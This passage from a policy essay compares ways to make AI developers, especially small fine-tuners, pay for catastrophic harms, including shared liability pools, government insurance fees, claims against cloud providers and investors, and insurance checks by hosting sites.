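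Exclusive liability is a more serious problem for uncovered developers. A nuclear plant has one operator, but several companies may work on one AI model. Suppose a large laboratory trained the base model and the company with $20 million fine-tuned it to attack power grids. If only the laboratory were liable, the fine-tuner would owe nothing however careless it had been, and if only the fine-tuner were liable, victims would lose their claim against the only company able to pay. An exclusive liability scheme for AI would have to preserve negligence claims against everyone outside it, which would lose some of the simplicity that insurers value.

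### Shared liability among frontier developers

The Price-Anderson Act already makes reactor owners pay for each other's accidents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, modelled on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for in full, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from the computation it uses, its models' parameter counts and its AI revenue.

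Suppose a laboratory with $20 billion causes $50 billion of damage, and the formula assigns the other three members 50%, 30% and 20% of the $30 billion shortfall. They would owe $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion.

This gives competitors a reason to care about each other's safety. If the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the member with the 50% share expects to pay $15 million a year. Halving the risk at the other laboratory would save it $7.5 million a year, so it would gain from developing a $5 million safety tool and giving it away. Under ordinary liability, it gains nothing from making a competitor safer. Friedman expects members to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps to form a mutual insurer. He would add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that this cooperation is legal.

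A developer that could pass its losses to competitors might become more careless. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the others only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also considers charging them earlier, in case the bankruptcy of a leading laboratory would put its staff and technology in worse hands. The others could then treat their payments as loans.

However, the pool would give the industry a shared interest in defeating victims' claims. In the example, three of the richest companies would save $30 billion if the laboratory won in court, so they would have a strong reason to pay for its lawyers and to lobby for weaker liability. Friedman accepts that his scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. An antitrust exemption would also make it easier for large companies to agree on rules that handicap smaller competitors.

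Companies inside and outside the pool don't share liability for each other's accidents. If the company with $20 million caused the blackout, its victims would still collect only $20 million. Friedman warns that a fixed threshold could soon miss smaller dangerous models, and his pool has the same weakness.

If the pool did admit the small company, the other members would owe up to $9.98 billion for the blackout and would want to watch the company closely. But the company's share of the liability for another member's accident would be close to zero, because a small hacking model scores low on computation, parameters and revenue. The formula would not discourage the company from building such a model, so its competitors in the pool would have to do that by inspecting the company.

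### The state as insurer of last resort

Some losses are too large for any insurance pool, and governments usually end up paying for part of them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each training run and, in return, cover catastrophic losses that no insurer could.

A fee equal to the expected damage avoids the problem of a developer being unable to pay for the damage it causes, because the developer pays the fee while it still has money. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the fee would be $20 million. Without the fee, the company with $20 million would expect to lose only $2,000, because it can't lose more than it has. The fee would lead it to train the model only if it expected to earn more than the fee and could raise the money.

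To set the fees, a government agency would regularly survey experts and developers about the chance that a model of a given size causes a given disaster. It would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people earn most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, so the agency could ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

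The method rewards honesty, but honest experts may still be wrong about an event that has never happened. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the amount of computation. He criticises the fees that the federal government charged nuclear operators because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. A fee that depends only on computation has the same defect, because two developers that train equally large models would pay the same even if only one tested its model thoroughly.

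Only developers above a threshold would take part. Trout would measure "effective compute", the number of training operations multiplied by a factor for the training method's efficiency. A model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations by a method three times as efficient as the standard would count as 1.5×10²⁶. That could bring in some developers that the state frontier AI laws miss. A firm that fine-tunes a published model would still not be covered, unless the government counted the original training too.

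The fees could nevertheless help small firms by paying for safety research. Trout would have the government add to developers' contributions using a formula that favours projects with many supporters:

**total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²**

If one developer gives $1 million to a project, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $250,000 each, the government adds $3 million, and the project receives $4 million. A small firm that would never spend $300,000 on testing might well use a free tool that did the same job.

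### Suing the companies and people around the developer

Victims can also look for a defendant with more money. This requires no new fund, although current law often gives them a weak claim.

**The developer of the base model.** If a large laboratory published the model that the company with $20 million fine-tuned, victims could argue that publishing it was careless. Under the ARCH Act, they would not have to make that argument if the laboratory were a frontier developer. The best objection to this liability is that publishers might withdraw their models, as the suppliers of implant materials withdrew theirs. The claim is less useful if the fine-tuner started from a model whose developer is bankrupt, foreign or equally small. It is more useful when the laboratory keeps its weights private and fine-tunes the model on its own servers for customers, because the laboratory can then see what a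 customer is training the model to do, and refuse.

**Cloud and hosting companies.** The largest cloud providers could pay almost any judgment. But a company that supplies an ordinary service is rarely liable for a customer's carelessness unless it had some reason to know about it, and a site that hosts other people's models might claim protection under Section 230. Wider liability could also hurt careful firms. If a provider earns $200,000 from a small developer and takes on a 1 in 100,000 chance of owing $10 billion, its expected loss is $100,000, half its revenue from that customer. Investigating the customer properly might cost as much, so the provider might turn small AI developers away.

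Limited liability usually protects a company's investors and parent company from having to pay for its torts. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for a company's torts in proportion to their holdings. A fund that owned a tenth of the company would then owe $1 billion of a $10 billion liability, so it would ask about safety before investing. The main objection is that rich investors would sell their shares to people with few assets, or invest through funds that hold little else.

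**Officers and directors.** Ramakrishnan would make officers and directors personally liable in some cases, but companies usually protect them with directors-and-officers insurance. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse this cover because of a safety problem that staff reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement. That might make executives act on such reports, but it could equally make them discourage staff from writing any. The agreement also binds only the companies that signed it. For a small company, the bigger worry is that sensible people would refuse to join its board, leaving decisions to those who care least about the danger.

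### Deciding in advance who is dangerous

A pool or a fee, like Weil's insurance requirement, needs an authority to decide beforehand which developers it covers and to check that they comply, whereas ordinary liability does not.

| Remedy | Whom it would bind | Company with $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's insurance mandate | A few developers at the frontier | Left out |
| Weil's insurance mandate | Developers of models with dangerous abilities | Covered, if someone has tested its model |
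| Shared residual liability | Frontier developers | Left out |
| Government insurance with fees | Developers above a threshold of effective compute | Left out, unless its training is unusually efficient |
| Claims against richer companies | Nobody in advance | Affected only through its suppliers and backers |

An insurance mandate that applies above a compute threshold leaves out the same companies as the frontier AI laws. If the mandate instead applies to models with dangerous abilities, an authority must test models or trust developers to test their own, and a developer that might have to buy expensive insurance has one more reason not to test for those abilities.

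Compulsory insurance works for cars because vehicles have number plates and police can stop them, and for nuclear reactors because nobody can run one without a licence. AI developers need no licence, and a model leaves no visible trace until someone uses it.

A fine for being uninsured, like damages, can't take more than the company has. If insurance costs $1 million a year and the company can lose at most $20 million, it gains by complying only if its chance of being caught each year is above 5%. If the premium is $12 million, that chance must be above 60%. The threat of prison would help, but prosecutors would still need to find the company.

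### Conditions set by cloud providers, hosting sites and customers

Private companies that already deal with small developers could do some of this checking. Trout notes that cyber insurers now work with the big cloud providers, which hold much of the information insurers need about their customers. A cloud provider could ask for proof of insurance before it rents out enough chips for a large training run. The provider could change its conditions in a week, whereas a legislature might take years to change a threshold.

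Insurance checks by cloud providers would catch some companies that train a model from scratch just below 10²⁶ operations. They would rarely catch fine-tuners, because fine-tuning needs so little computing that a provider can't easily distinguish it from other jobs, and some fine-tuners can use their own machines. Providers also compete for customers, so they need a reason to ask about insurance. A legislature could give them one by shielding a provider from claims over a customer's model only if it had checked the customer's insurance. The ARCH Act exempts cloud providers from its strict liability without requiring this check.

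Sites that host published models are better placed to reach the fine-tuners. A site could run the same hacking test on every uploaded model before its weights spread, however little computation the developer used. If a model did well, the site could ask for insurance or refuse to list the model until the developer offered it only through a monitored service.

A determined publisher could use its own website instead, but the company in the power grid example published its weights to attract customers and would lose much of its audience by leaving the popular sites. Hobbyists would be hurt more, since few could find an insurer willing to cover them. A private company would also, in effect, decide which research the public can see. Hosting sites would probably not take on this role unless they feared being sued themselves.

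Business customers already impose a condition of this kind. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect customers of its AI tools from copyright claims, and competitors soon had to offer the same. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work or consult for an AI insurance company, report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller vendors have bought insurance so that they can make similar promises. To get the insurance, a vendor has to adopt the safeguards the insurer requires. This requirement doesn't depend on a statute or compute threshold, so even a ten-person firm has a reason to comply.

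But customers ask for protection against their own losses, such as those from copyright claims or faulty answers. They have little reason to pay more for a supplier whose policy also covers strangers harmed in a blackout. A company that gives its model weights away has no paying customers who could ask for protection.

Lenders and investors could also require insurance from a company without customers. Banks often refuse to finance large buildings without terrorism insurance, and major construction projects stalled after the September 11 attacks in 2001 when insurers withdrew that cover. A venture fund could similarly require catastrophe cover before it invests in an AI developer. But a bank wants insurance to protect its loan if the building is destroyed, whereas a fund can lose only its stake, however much damage the model does to other people.
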